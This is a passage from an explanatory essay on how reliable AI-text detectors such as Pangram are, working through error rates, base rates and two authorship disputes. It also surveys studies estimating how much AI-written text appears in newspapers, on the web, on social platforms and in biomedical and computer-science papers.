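Because sensitivity can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, a measured gap between the two also gives a minimum for TV. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed at most 2.7 percent of the AI ones, so TV was at least about 0.97 for those genres and models, allowing for sampling error. According to Ronacher's *Interpreting Pangram* (2026), Pangram now claims to miss only 0.34 percent of AI text. Combined with its claimed false positive rate, that would put TV above 0.99 on the company's test data.

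Garland cites much lower estimates of TV, about 0.2 to 0.4, which Sadasivan and colleagues obtained for 300-token passages from models of the GPT-3 era. If TV were 0.4 in the newer tests, a detector with no false positives could have caught at most 40 percent of the AI passages. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that TV is hard to estimate from a finite sample, and a method that overlooks real differences will underestimate it.

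Newer models still write in a recognisable way. Pangram reports that it classified 998 of 1,000 texts from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as fully AI-generated. The bound is therefore a warning about what would happen if models came to write like people, which current models, used in the ordinary way, do not yet do. Poor results on text from rewriting tools do not prove that models write like people, since the detector may just be bad. A detector's success is more informative, because no detector can separate two sources that do not differ.

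The same may not hold for every group of writers. Pangram reports no false positives among 25,996 student essays, including those by English learners and by students with disabilities. If it also catches most AI essays written for the same assignments, none of these groups as a whole can write as much like a model as the students in Garland's example. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily Bender (2026) doubts the result because perfect scores often point to a flawed test, such as one whose texts were also in the training data. Bender also objects that the company presents false positives and missed AI texts in separate case studies, since a detector can always reduce one kind of error by making more of the other.

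### How often a flag is right

The chance that a model wrote a flagged article depends on both the detector's error rates and how common AI writing is among the articles tested.

Suppose that 3 percent of 10,000 op-eds, or 300, are AI-written, and that a detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent flags 270 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it also flags about ten of the 9,700 human-written op-eds, and about 96.5 percent of its flags are right. At a rate of 1 percent, it flags 97 human-written op-eds, and only about 74 percent of its flags are right. A shorter way to do the sum uses odds:

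```
odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity / false positive rate)
```

The odds before testing are 3 to 97. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a flag multiplies them by 900, to about 28 to 1. At a rate of 1 percent, it multiplies them by 90, to slightly less than 3 to 1. The relevant rate is the one for writers like the person under suspicion. For the columnist who has a fifth of their honest work flagged, the multiplier is only 4.5. With the same starting odds, a flag on that columnist's work would be right about 12 percent of the time.

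It is hard to estimate how likely an article in the news is to be AI-written before running a detector on it. Many readers test op-eds that already sound like a chatbot, rather than picking them at random. Those op-eds are more likely to involve AI, but they also include work by the human writers whose style is closest to a model's.

A detector's percentage does not prove who wrote a text either. Schnell points out that it can be the probability that a model wrote an essay only if it includes an assumption about how common AI essays are. Certainty would require a text that no person could have written.

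### The Alpert essay

On 25 November 2026, the *New York Times* published an essay by Jonathan Alpert that argued against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted Pangram results that classified more than 70 percent of the text as AI-generated. Dupré got the same result, then tested some of Alpert's other articles. Several from 2026, written for other outlets, scored above 90 percent, and a handful scored 100. Pangram classified the articles from the 2010s, including one for the *Times* in 2012, as entirely human-written.

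The older articles weaken one innocent explanation, that Alpert has always written like a model. The recent ones add less evidence than the same number of independent samples would, because if the detector is wrong about Alpert's current style, it could be wrong about all of them.

Alpert told Dupré that his writing had evolved over two decades and that many editors had helped shape it. He denied using AI for any of the articles and said the *Times* essay had gone through several rounds of revision with the paper's editors. He also suspected that some of the criticism was politically motivated. When Dupré asked whether AI had generated or edited any of the final text, Alpert replied that he had written the article himself and that he occasionally accepted spelling and grammar suggestions from his email or word-processing software.

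Some grammar tools now run on language models, and the *Times* forbids contributors to use generative AI even to "clean up" their writing. But occasional corrections seem unlikely to account for most of an essay. The scores are substantial evidence about the wording, but they cannot show who might have used a model or at what stage, and a style that had come to resemble a model's would produce the same scores. The *Times* did not respond to Dupré's request for comment. As of 1 December, the public evidence was mainly detector results and Alpert's denial.

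### The Caine Prize story

In the dispute over "The Blue Fighter", investigators could examine how the author had worked. The story, by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026. Within days, Vauhini Vara reported in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had classified the whole story as AI-generated, apart from a quotation from another author's poem. The prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, criticised the magazine for publishing before anyone had investigated, according to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026). She had heard of the allegation on a Friday, two days before the article appeared.

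Mutsaka (2026) reported in *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* that Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic crisis. When people pointed out that it differed from his earlier work, he answered that writers use different styles and can improve a great deal in five years or more.

After a month-long review, the Caine Prize announced on 11 November that the award stood. The findings, on its *Press* page, describe four draft documents and up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza had begun in April 2025 and finished in June, after long correspondence with the poet whose work inspired the story. Reviewers interviewed him, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the drafts' metadata. They found no evidence that generative AI had produced the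 story.

This evidence differs in kind from a detector score. Schnell points out that an interrogator can ask follow-up questions, while a detector has only the finished text. Drafts and letters can also show how a story developed. Metadata is weaker evidence on its own, because a file can record hours of editing without recording where each sentence came from. It is unclear from the published findings whether the investigator looked for passages pasted in whole, or whether Kundizeza used a grammar tool.

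The review did not persuade everyone. Chakrabarty (2026), who studies the effect of AI on literature, found in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?* that Pangram labelled Kundizeza's stories from 2018 and 2021 entirely human, but a guest post from 2025 entirely AI. Chakrabarty finds it hard to believe that a person wrote "The Blue Fighter" unaided, and wonders whether Kundizeza edited it with Grammarly, a writing assistant that now uses generative AI. Such editing could explain the score even if Kundizeza conceived and drafted the story himself, but Chakrabarty offers this only as a possibility.

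*The Atlantic* also stands by its article. In a statement to NPR, reported in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (5 December 2026), the magazine noted that Pangram had classified all 25 previous winners as fully human. That makes a large bias against the prize's winners unlikely. But by the 3/n rule of thumb, a detector that flags none of 25 human texts could still have a false positive rate as high as 12 percent.

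Much of the debate has been about race because, according to NPR, all the writers accused in this year's literary prize scandals were nonwhite. Wakatama calls the accusations racism, while Chakrabarty replies that no research has shown the best current detectors to be racially biased. Both could be right, because a detector with equal error rates can still lead to more false accusations against one group if readers check that group's work more often. If they test ten times as many stories by African writers as by European writers, a detector with the same false positive rate for both groups will wrongly flag about ten times as many African stories. Kundizeza told NPR that the decision was a "huge relief", but that some people still believe the Pangram score.

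## How common is AI-written text in newspapers, on blogs and across the web?

Researchers can use a detector to estimate how much AI text a large collection contains, even if the detector is not reliable enough to establish who wrote a single story. Errors on individual texts matter less in such estimates, as long as the researchers know roughly how often they occur and can correct for them.

### From a flagged share to a prevalence

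The texts a detector flags are the AI texts it catches plus the human texts it gets wrong:

```
flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 - prevalence) × false positive rate
```

Rearranging this gives the prevalence:

```
prevalence = (flagged share - false positive rate) / (sensitivity - false positive rate)
```

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. The hypothetical detector in the first section, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, flagged 6.4 percent of 10,000 articles. The correction gives (0.064 - 0.02) / (0.90 - 0.02) = 0.05, the share of articles that contained AI writing.

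An error in the false positive rate greatly distorts the estimate when AI text is rare. If the rate in this example were 4 percent, the estimate would fall from 5 percent to 2.8 percent. Sensitivity matters more when AI text is common. Suppose the detector flags 40 percent of a collection. Raising the false positive rate from 2 to 4 percent lowers the estimate only from 43 to 42 percent, but lowering the sensitivity from 90 to 70 percent raises it from 43 to 56 percent.

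Researchers can measure a detector's false positive rate by running it on pages from before 2022, where nearly every flag is a mistake. These pages can come from the same newspapers or web archive they want to study. They can't measure sensitivity in the same way, because nobody has a labelled set of the AI texts that newspapers and websites published. They have to use estimates from test collections, where the text is cleaner and often comes from older models.

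### American newspapers

The largest count for newspapers comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. The researchers collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It flagged 9.1 percent, labelling a little over half of these AI-generated and the rest mixed. Two of the paper's co-authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, founded Pangram, so the company helped carry out a study that relies on its product.

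The comparison with GPTZero gives some reassurance about the total. GPTZero agreed with about 78 percent of Pangram's AI labels in that test, but also flagged about 2 percent of the articles that Pangram had called human. If it treated the whole collection in the same way, it would flag about 9 percent too, though not all the same articles. (This is a rough calculation, because the 2 percent rests on only a handful of articles.)

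As a control, the researchers ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022. It flagged five, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Subtracting that rate hardly changes the 9.1 percent figure, and if Pangram detects 90 percent of AI text, the true prevalence would be about 10 percent. But the control pieces come from three national newspapers, while most of the collection comes from small local ones. A detector might make more mistakes on a local paper's formulaic weather report than on a *New York Times* column.

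The share of articles flagged varies widely between newspapers. Pangram flagged 1.7 percent of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. The circulation figures mostly date from 2019 and cover only about half of the articles. Two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15 percent, while Hearst's was below 1 percent. Pangram flagged 81 percent of weather articles at Advance Publications, which discloses that it uses AI for weather reports.

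Pangram also flagged 31 percent of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, against 8 percent of those in English. Machine translation of human-written stories is unlikely to explain most of the difference. When the researchers had a model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and tested them again, the scores fell on average, and translation was far more likely to hide AI text than to make human text look artificial. However, they tried only one translation program.

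Newspapers rarely told readers that they had used AI. The researchers examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven (3.5 percent) disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 12 had a public policy allowing AI, two had one prohibiting it and 186 had none. An earlier version of the paper found a similar rate, with five disclosures among 100 articles. Because each newspaper contributed one article, a newspaper that labels hundreds of automated weather reports counts no more than one that published a single flagged story. The share of all flagged articles with a disclosure could therefore be higher.

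The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one invented or incorrect claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong date, in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones.

### Opinion pages

The audit also covers a separate set of 44,803 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The flagged share rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025. Between June and September 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56 percent of opinion pieces and 0.71 percent of news articles in the three papers. The gap was widest at the *Post* (5.51 against 0.55 percent) and narrowest at the *Times* (2.94 against 1.80 percent).

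The control consists of older opinion pieces from the same pages, so it suits this collection much better. Allowing for chance, the false positive rate could be as high as about 0.23 percent, which is far too low to explain the rise. If news articles produce false positives at the same rate as opinion pieces, a rate that high could explain up to a third of the flags on news articles.

Guest writers account for most of the difference between opinion and news. The 219 people with at least one flagged opinion piece were mostly occasional contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5 percent. Pangram labeled about 86 percent of the flagged opinion pieces as mixed, meaning partly AI-written and partly human-written.

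In *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Albergotti (2026) repeated the exercise for the news site Semafor, using 310 guest pieces that the three newspapers had published over about a month. Pangram labelled ten as at least 80 percent AI and another 40 as partly AI, or about one piece in six altogether. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it would flag fewer than one of 310 human-written pieces on average.

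The share among guest writers may well have grown, but comparing one in six with the 4.56 percent from a year earlier doesn't show by how much. The earlier figure includes staff columnists, whom Pangram rarely flags, and Pangram changed its categories between the two counts to pick out lighter AI assistance.

The *Times* and the *Post* both prohibit guest writers from drafting with AI, yet together they published 29 of the 50 flagged pieces. One was an essay in the *Post* by the provost of Dartmouth College, about universities and AI cheating. Pangram scored it as 100 percent AI. The provost told Albergotti that the thinking was original and that ChatGPT had only refined a few arguments and checked the grammar.

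### A quarter of the web, or a tenth

Visokay and colleagues, who also measured several of the error rates in earlier sections, made the most thorough estimate of how much text on the web is AI-written. They used 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. From each snapshot they selected up to 20,000 domains (website addresses such as example.com), including all of the roughly 900 with the most important incoming links, and then sampled pages within each domain. They weighted the resulting 5.1 million pages to represent all pages in each snapshot that had at least 500 characters of main text.

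In August 2026, an estimated 23.6 percent of such pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The figure was 32.8 percent for English-only pages, 20.2 percent for pages mixing English with another language, and 17.0 percent for pages with no English. It was 29.5 percent on .com domains and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov. It was 11.6 percent on the most heavily linked domains and 27.5 percent on the least linked, which make up 90 percent of all domains. People probably visit the heavily linked sites more, so a typical reader may encounter less AI text than the overall estimate suggests.

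These figures come from a more detailed version of the correction. Visokay and colleagues used 30 snapshots from before 2022 as a control to estimate separate false positive rates by language, type of domain, text length and number of links. They needed separate rates because their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 28.5 percent of old bilingual pages as AI-written. Without any correction, the estimated share of AI text on bilingual pages in 2019 would have been higher than the corrected estimate for 2026.

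The statistical range around the overall estimate, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, understates its uncertainty. The model allows the detectors' error rates to change once, after 2021, and then holds them constant. In a small pilot, the researchers let the false positive rate drift between snapshots, and the latest estimates ranged from 9 to 22 percent, depending on how much drift they allowed. A rise in flagged pages could come from more AI text or more false positives, and researchers cannot tell which from the pages alone.

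The second detector, Binoculars, does little to settle this. It was meant to be an independent check on English pages, but in the most recent snapshots it flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. The estimate therefore depends mostly on Open Pangram.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and detector in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, but got a much lower number. They took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, Open Pangram found significant signs of AI writing on 10 percent of the pages, less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages from one month later.

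### Why the two counts differ

The largest part of the gap probably comes from which pages each team counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded login screens, menus and other pages with little text, which make up about 42 percent of Common Crawl's captures. Bestvater and colleagues did not exclude pages for having little text. If such pages contain no AI text and are equally common among English pages, then 32.8 percent of the text-rich pages is 19 percent of all pages.

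Error correction accounts for some of the remainder. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages flagged, without adjusting for the AI text that Open Pangram misses. The detector caught about 73 percent of fully AI-generated English text in the tests that Visokay and colleagues used, and in the Pew study it flagged about 1 percent of pages from 2021 and 2022. With those error rates, it would flag about 15 percent of pages if the true prevalence were 19 percent.

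The two teams also chose different cut-offs. According to the methodology that Pew Research Center published with the essay, a page counted if it scored at least 0.2, a level chosen to match the results of the commercial Pangram 3.3. With Visokay and colleagues' cut-off, the detector flagged 4.5 percent of old English-only pages, against about 1 percent in the Pew study, so their version seems to have been easier to trigger. But the teams also gave the detector different text. Bestvater and colleagues used everything in the body of a page, probably including menus and footers, which could dilute the score of an AI-written article, while Visokay and colleagues first extracted the main text. Because the studies differ in both cut-off and input text, it is impossible to say how much each matters.

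Weighting should explain little of the gap, because a simple random sample gives every page the same weight and Visokay and colleagues weighted their results to do the same. Weighting does affect the comparison of error rates. The 4.5 percent rate is unweighted, and false positives were most common on heavily linked sites, which the team deliberately oversampled. Weighted by each tier's share of pages, the rate would be closer to 3 percent.

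Visokay and colleagues tried to reconcile the two studies. They calculated that, without text extraction, their detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of all English-language captures. That range is above Pew's 10 percent, although they wrote that it "brackets" Pew's figure, so part of the difference remains unexplained. One possible cause is that Pew's English-language sample included bilingual pages, which contain less AI text.

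The commercial detector, Pangram 3.3, supports the upward trend that both studies report. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of its pages through Pangram 3.3, which agreed with Open Pangram on 96 percent of them and also showed a steady increase. Pangram 3.3 flagged very few of the oldest pages, so the 1 percent that Open Pangram flagged were probably almost all errors. A growing number of false positives from Open Pangram is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, although the two programs are related and could share a fault.

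The 10 percent figure is best read as the share of all English pages in the archive that a detector flags. The 32.8 percent figure is an estimate of the share of English-only pages with a reasonable amount of text that contain any AI writing. People collecting prose from the web usually discard near-empty pages, so the higher figure is closer to the share they would find, though it is more uncertain.

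### New pages

Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, so AI text makes up a larger share of new pages than of all pages. In the Pew study, 35 percent of the July 2026 pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI. Fortune (2026) reported this as more than a third of all web pages published since then, but only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a date in their code, and these are not a random sample. Blogs and news sites are probably more likely to date their pages than shops or local businesses.

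Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrived at 35 percent for pages first saved by the Internet Archive around mid-2025. They sampled pages for 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025 and used the oldest saved copy of each, so that later rewriting could not affect the result. They ran the longest paragraph of each English page through version 3 of the detector Pangram, excluding paragraphs of fewer than 100 words. Pangram gave the team a research grant, which the team says it applied for only after choosing the detector.

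The longest-paragraph rule can overstate or understate the amount of AI text, because it labels a whole page as AI or human based on one paragraph, regardless of who wrote the rest. It also excludes pages made up of brief product descriptions or lists. The AI share among newly written pages may be higher than 35 percent, because a page can be years old when the archive first saves it.

The two 35 percent figures match partly by coincidence. Pew's is an average over everything published in more than three and a half years, including early 2023, when few people used models to write. Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers pages first saved in a single period, a year before the latest Pew sample. If the share among new pages has kept rising, it should now be well above Pew's average.

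Dolezal and colleagues also found that pages with AI text were more alike in meaning than the others (an average similarity of 0.070 against 0.053, where 1 would mean identical) and much more positive in tone. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month and the rate of factual errors, but with only 33 monthly averages, they could easily have missed a modest effect. The newspaper audit, which compared articles directly, found a large difference in accuracy.

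The highest widely quoted figure comes from the marketing agency Graphite. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) used 55,400 English-language articles and lists from Common Crawl, dated January 2020 to March 2026. Researchers ran each one through Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, another commercial detector, and averaged the results. The share of new articles that were primarily AI-generated reached 35.9 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within two. It has stayed close to 50 percent since early 2025.

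Graphite included only pages whose code identifies them to search engines as articles. Companies that compete for search traffic have strong reasons to add this label and to produce articles cheaply, so the sample may contain a larger share of AI text than new pages in general. Graphite attributes the plateau to AI articles performing poorly in search results. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that classifying each article as either AI or human also hides writing that mixes the two.

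In the study's control, Pangram flagged 1.8 percent of the 15,700 articles dated before December 2022, but its false positive rate may be lower because some of the text may be newer than its date. Graphite used the date shown for each article and appears to have taken the text from a 2026 snapshot. Some site owners may have later used a model to rewrite an old article, or put an old date on a new one, and those flags would then be correct. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 pages that Common Crawl had captured before 2022, though the Pangram versions and the types of page differ between the two studies.

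The table shows how different the four studies' units are.

| Study | What it counts | Period | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text, all languages | August 2026 | 23.6% (32.8% for English only), corrected |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10%, uncorrected |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35%, uncorrected |
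| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive | Mid-2025 | 35%, uncorrected |
| Graphite | New English articles, primarily AI | Early 2026 | 50%, uncorrected |

The share of AI text among all pages can keep rising while the share among new ones stays flat, so Graphite's plateau may not conflict with Visokay and colleagues' finding that growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 since. If new pages replaced a random fifth of the web each year and half of them contained AI text, the overall share would rise from zero to 10 percent after one year, 18 after two and 24.4 after three.

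In that example, however, growth slows each year, so the faster growth in Visokay and colleagues' estimates must have another cause. AI text may still be spreading on pages that Graphite did not count, such as those of shops and local businesses. Owners may be rewriting old pages, or the detector's errors may be changing. The two studies do not contain enough information to choose between these explanations.

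### LinkedIn, Medium and Substack

Web archives tell us little about social media, because many platforms block crawlers or require a login. The broadest comparison comes from Pangram's browser extension, which scores posts as people scroll past them. The company analysed about a million posts from April to June 2026. The Decoder reported the share that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated:

| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Longer posts |
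|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The posts are not a random sample of each platform. They come from users of the extension who agreed to share their results, as 404 Media explains, and people who install an AI detector may follow different accounts from everyone else. Popular posts are also more likely to be included than unpopular ones. The figures therefore describe what these users saw, which may be more relevant to readers than the share of AI-written text in everything posted, but is not a measure of that share.

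Originality.ai, a competitor of Pangram, reports twice as much AI text on LinkedIn. Its *LinkedIn AI Content Study* classified 81.2 percent of 5,000 public posts from July 2026 as likely AI. False positives cannot explain much of the difference, because they would add at most four percentage points even at the rate Originality.ai had in Epoch AI's test. The choice of posts probably matters more, because the study covered nine selected topics and only posts of at least 100 words. Pangram's figure also leaves out posts it classified as partly AI, while Originality.ai may have counted many edited posts as likely AI.

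Another Originality.ai study examined 3,368 long posts from 2025 by 99 influential LinkedIn users and classified 53.7 percent as likely AI, according to PPC Land. Readers would normally take such posts as the named person's own words. However, some of these people may never have written their own posts, and in those cases a model may have replaced a human assistant.

Substack, where writers publish newsletters and often charge for them, has less AI text in every count so far. eWeek reported that in 2024 GPTZero checked 25 to 30 posts from each of the 100 most popular newsletters and concluded that ten probably used AI, seven of them heavily. This is a share of newsletters, so it cannot be compared directly with Pangram's figure from two years later, which is a share of posts.

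Punctuation provides some evidence that does not depend on AI detectors. Brewster (2026), in *AI-Generated Substacks?*, counted em dashes, which models use heavily, in 1,276 essays from 143 leading Substack publications. The average essay had about one per 1,000 words before ChatGPT and nearly five in the first four months of 2026. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes roughly doubled on dated web pages between early 2023 and early 2026. People can pick up the habit of using em dashes from what they read, so these counts support the general trend but cannot show what share of text is AI-written.

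### Pages that name no author

None of these percentages measures how many texts carry a false byline, and most web pages carry no personal byline. Visokay and colleagues found the most AI text on domains that few other sites link to, such as those of a dog-walking service in Louisville, a German hair salon and a French roofing contractor. If the roofer has a model write a page about gutters, that page contains AI text but doesn't attribute it to any particular person.

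Newspaper articles usually name a writer. In the audit, 1,453 of 34,608 writers, or about 4 percent, had some flagged work. Multiplying the share of articles that were flagged (9.1 percent) by the share without a disclosure (96.5 percent) suggests that nearly 9 percent of articles contain undisclosed AI text. This is not a rate of misattribution, because in many of these articles a model may only have polished a reporter's draft, which some newspapers allow without a notice.

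The audit did find some false bylines. One outlet, the *Argonaut*, appeared to consist entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters. The overall count also misses some misleading attributions. Pangram classified a *Calexico Chronicle* story about a school grant as human-written, and the reporter probably did write it. But the story quotes a statement that the researchers judged to be AI-generated and that the reporter probably received in that form, so the quoted words may not be the speaker's own.

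## How common is AI writing in academic papers and peer reviews?

Academic papers name the people responsible for them, so AI text in a paper nearly always appears under a human name. But many researchers use a model only to polish their English, and detectors are least consistent on polished drafts. Two other methods use word frequencies to estimate the AI share of a collection without classifying individual papers.

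### Excess vocabulary

Language models overuse certain words, including "delve", "crucial" and "showcasing". The cause may be the stage of training where people rate a model's answers. If raters take some words as a sign of good writing, the model learns to use them more. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) treats this explanation as plausible but unproven.

The excess vocabulary method compares how often a word appears with the frequency expected from earlier years. It is adapted from research that estimated the COVID death toll by comparing actual deaths with expected deaths. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They calculated the share of each year's abstracts that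 contained each word, extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, and compared it with the actual figures. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. Common words had smaller ratios but larger gaps in percentage points. For example, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

Vocabulary also changes suddenly when research topics change. In 2020 and 2021, words such as "lockdown", "coronavirus" and "remdesivir" became much more common, and nearly all the excess words of those years described what the research was about. In 2024, almost all the excess words were style words, such as "underscores", and two-thirds of these 379 words were verbs. A new disease cannot explain that increase in style words.

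The gap between a word's actual and expected frequency gives a lower bound on AI use. Suppose "crucial" normally appears in 10 percent of abstracts. A model edits 400 out of 1,000 abstracts, and 100 of those end up containing the word. The other 600 contain it at the normal rate, which adds 60. The word therefore appears in 160 abstracts instead of the expected 100, a gap of 6 percentage points, although the model edited 40 percent of the abstracts. The gap leaves out the 300 edited abstracts without the word and the 40 that would have contained it anyway.

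Counting abstracts that contain at least one of several marker words raises the lower bound. Kobak and colleagues tried two sets with no words in common. The 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 percent, and the ten common ones, including "across", "insights" and "particularly", gave 13.4 percent. Their lower bound for 2024 is the average, 13.5 percent, or at least 200,000 papers a year.

The bound was about 5 percent for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia, about 20 percent for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41 percent for computational papers from China. Native English speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the unnatural words, which could explain part of the difference.

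### Why 13.5 percent and 89 percent can both be right

Two members of that team then produced a much higher figure. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated that a model had helped write or edit 89 percent of biomedical papers from December 2025. They used the full text of 1.19 million open-access papers, the same 379 marker words and a tighter bound:

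```
q = (1 - β) × p_human + β × p_LLM

β = (q - p_human) / (p_LLM - p_human) ≥ (q - p_human) / (1 - p_human)
```

Here β is the share of papers that a model touched, and q is the share that contain a marker word. The term p_human is the share that would contain the word if no model had touched any of the papers, and p_LLM is the share that would contain it if a model had touched all of them. Nobody can observe p_LLM directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so setting it to 1 gives a lower bound on β. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, against an expected 33 percent. The gap alone gives a lower bound of 17 percent, and dividing it by 0.67 (1 − p_human) raises the bound to 25 percent.

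The bound is close to the true share if nearly every AI-edited text contains at least one marker word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tried sets of marker words of different sizes, discarded those with large statistical errors and took the highest remaining bound as their estimate. In simulated collections, this estimate came within two percentage points of the true share. But the simulation held human vocabulary constant, so it didn't test how well the method works when people change how they write.

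The team also produced estimates for 2024, which help to explain the distance between 13.5 and 89 percent.

| Study | Text and method | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Abstracts, simple gap | 2024 | At least 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Abstracts, tighter bound | 2024 | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full papers, tighter bound | 2024 | 52% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full papers, tighter bound | All of 2025 | 77% |
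| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full papers, tighter bound | December 2025 | 89% |

For 2024 abstracts, the tighter bound more than doubles the figure, although the two studies also used different selections of papers. Counting full papers instead of abstracts adds another 21 percentage points, because a paper counts if a model left a trace anywhere in it. Growth between 2024 and the end of 2025 accounts for the remaining 37 points.

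The 89 percent figure is not the share of text that models wrote. When the researchers took a random passage of 255 words from each paper, about the length of an abstract, the estimate for December 2025 was 40 percent. It was 68 percent for passages from Discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and 32 percent for passages from Methods sections. These figures may be somewhat low, because a model is less likely to use a marker word in a short passage.

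### The mixture method

The second method uses samples of AI writing instead of extending a trend. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed it for peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. It treats a collection as a blend of two sources:

```
(1 - α) × P + α × Q
```

P is the distribution of human writing, Q is the distribution of AI writing, and α is the AI share. To estimate P, the team measured how often each adjective appeared in the sentences of reviews from before ChatGPT. To estimate Q, they had a model review papers under the same instructions and measured its adjectives. They then looked for the α that makes the new collection most probable, which is the value that maximises this sum:

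```
sum over every sentence x of log[ (1 - α) × P(x) + α × Q(x) ]
```

Suppose "meticulous" appears in 0.1 percent of human sentences, 2.1 percent of AI sentences and 0.3 percent of the sentences in a new collection. The collection's rate is a tenth of the way from the human rate to the AI rate, so this word alone gives an α of 10 percent. The full method combines the evidence from all the adjectives. Because α is a share of sentences, 10 percent could mean that one reviewer in ten submitted a fully generated review, or that every reviewer had a tenth of their sentences rewritten.

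Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixes of human and AI reviews in known proportions, and its estimates were off by at most 2.4 percentage points. The estimate, α, mostly measures substantial rewriting. Having ChatGPT correct the typos and grammar of human reviews barely changed it, but when a model expanded a reviewer's bullet points into a full review, the method counted nearly all of the result as AI.

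Estimates of the AI share depend on how closely the sample AI text matches the AI text people actually produce. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two teams applied mixture models to the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, and one estimated an AI share of 35 percent and the other 18 percent. The team with the lower estimate later extended its work to 1.12 million papers. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that the AI share in September 2024 was 23 percent for abstracts in computer science and 9 percent for those in the *Nature* family of journals.

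The human samples also have to match the papers being tested. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) studied computer science papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The site had just restricted computer science papers that survey earlier research, partly because of AI-generated submissions. The study used titles and abstracts to compare these survey papers with the others. On papers from 2020 to 2022, the mixture method attributed 13.1 percent of the survey papers and 1.9 percent of the others to AI, and nearly all of that must be error. Survey authors may always have favoured adjectives that models also use often, such as "comprehensive".

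After correcting for these errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula from the previous section, they estimated that models generated 21.4 percent of survey papers and 14.0 percent of other papers between 2023 and 2025. For 2025 alone, the figures were 28.2 and 18.9 percent. The detector Pangram, which flagged none of the papers from before ChatGPT, gave 43.3 and 23.3 percent for 2025. The estimates from the two methods differ widely, but both are higher for survey papers. Because there are far fewer survey papers, the estimated number of AI-generated papers was still almost six times as high among other papers.

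### Borrowed words, newer models and edited English

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which applies the excess vocabulary method to Korean, cites the objection that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of AI use. People can pick up words that models use often and then use them without AI help. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" are spreading in spontaneous speech. A scientist who picks up "delve" this way and uses it in a paper adds to the estimated AI share under both methods.

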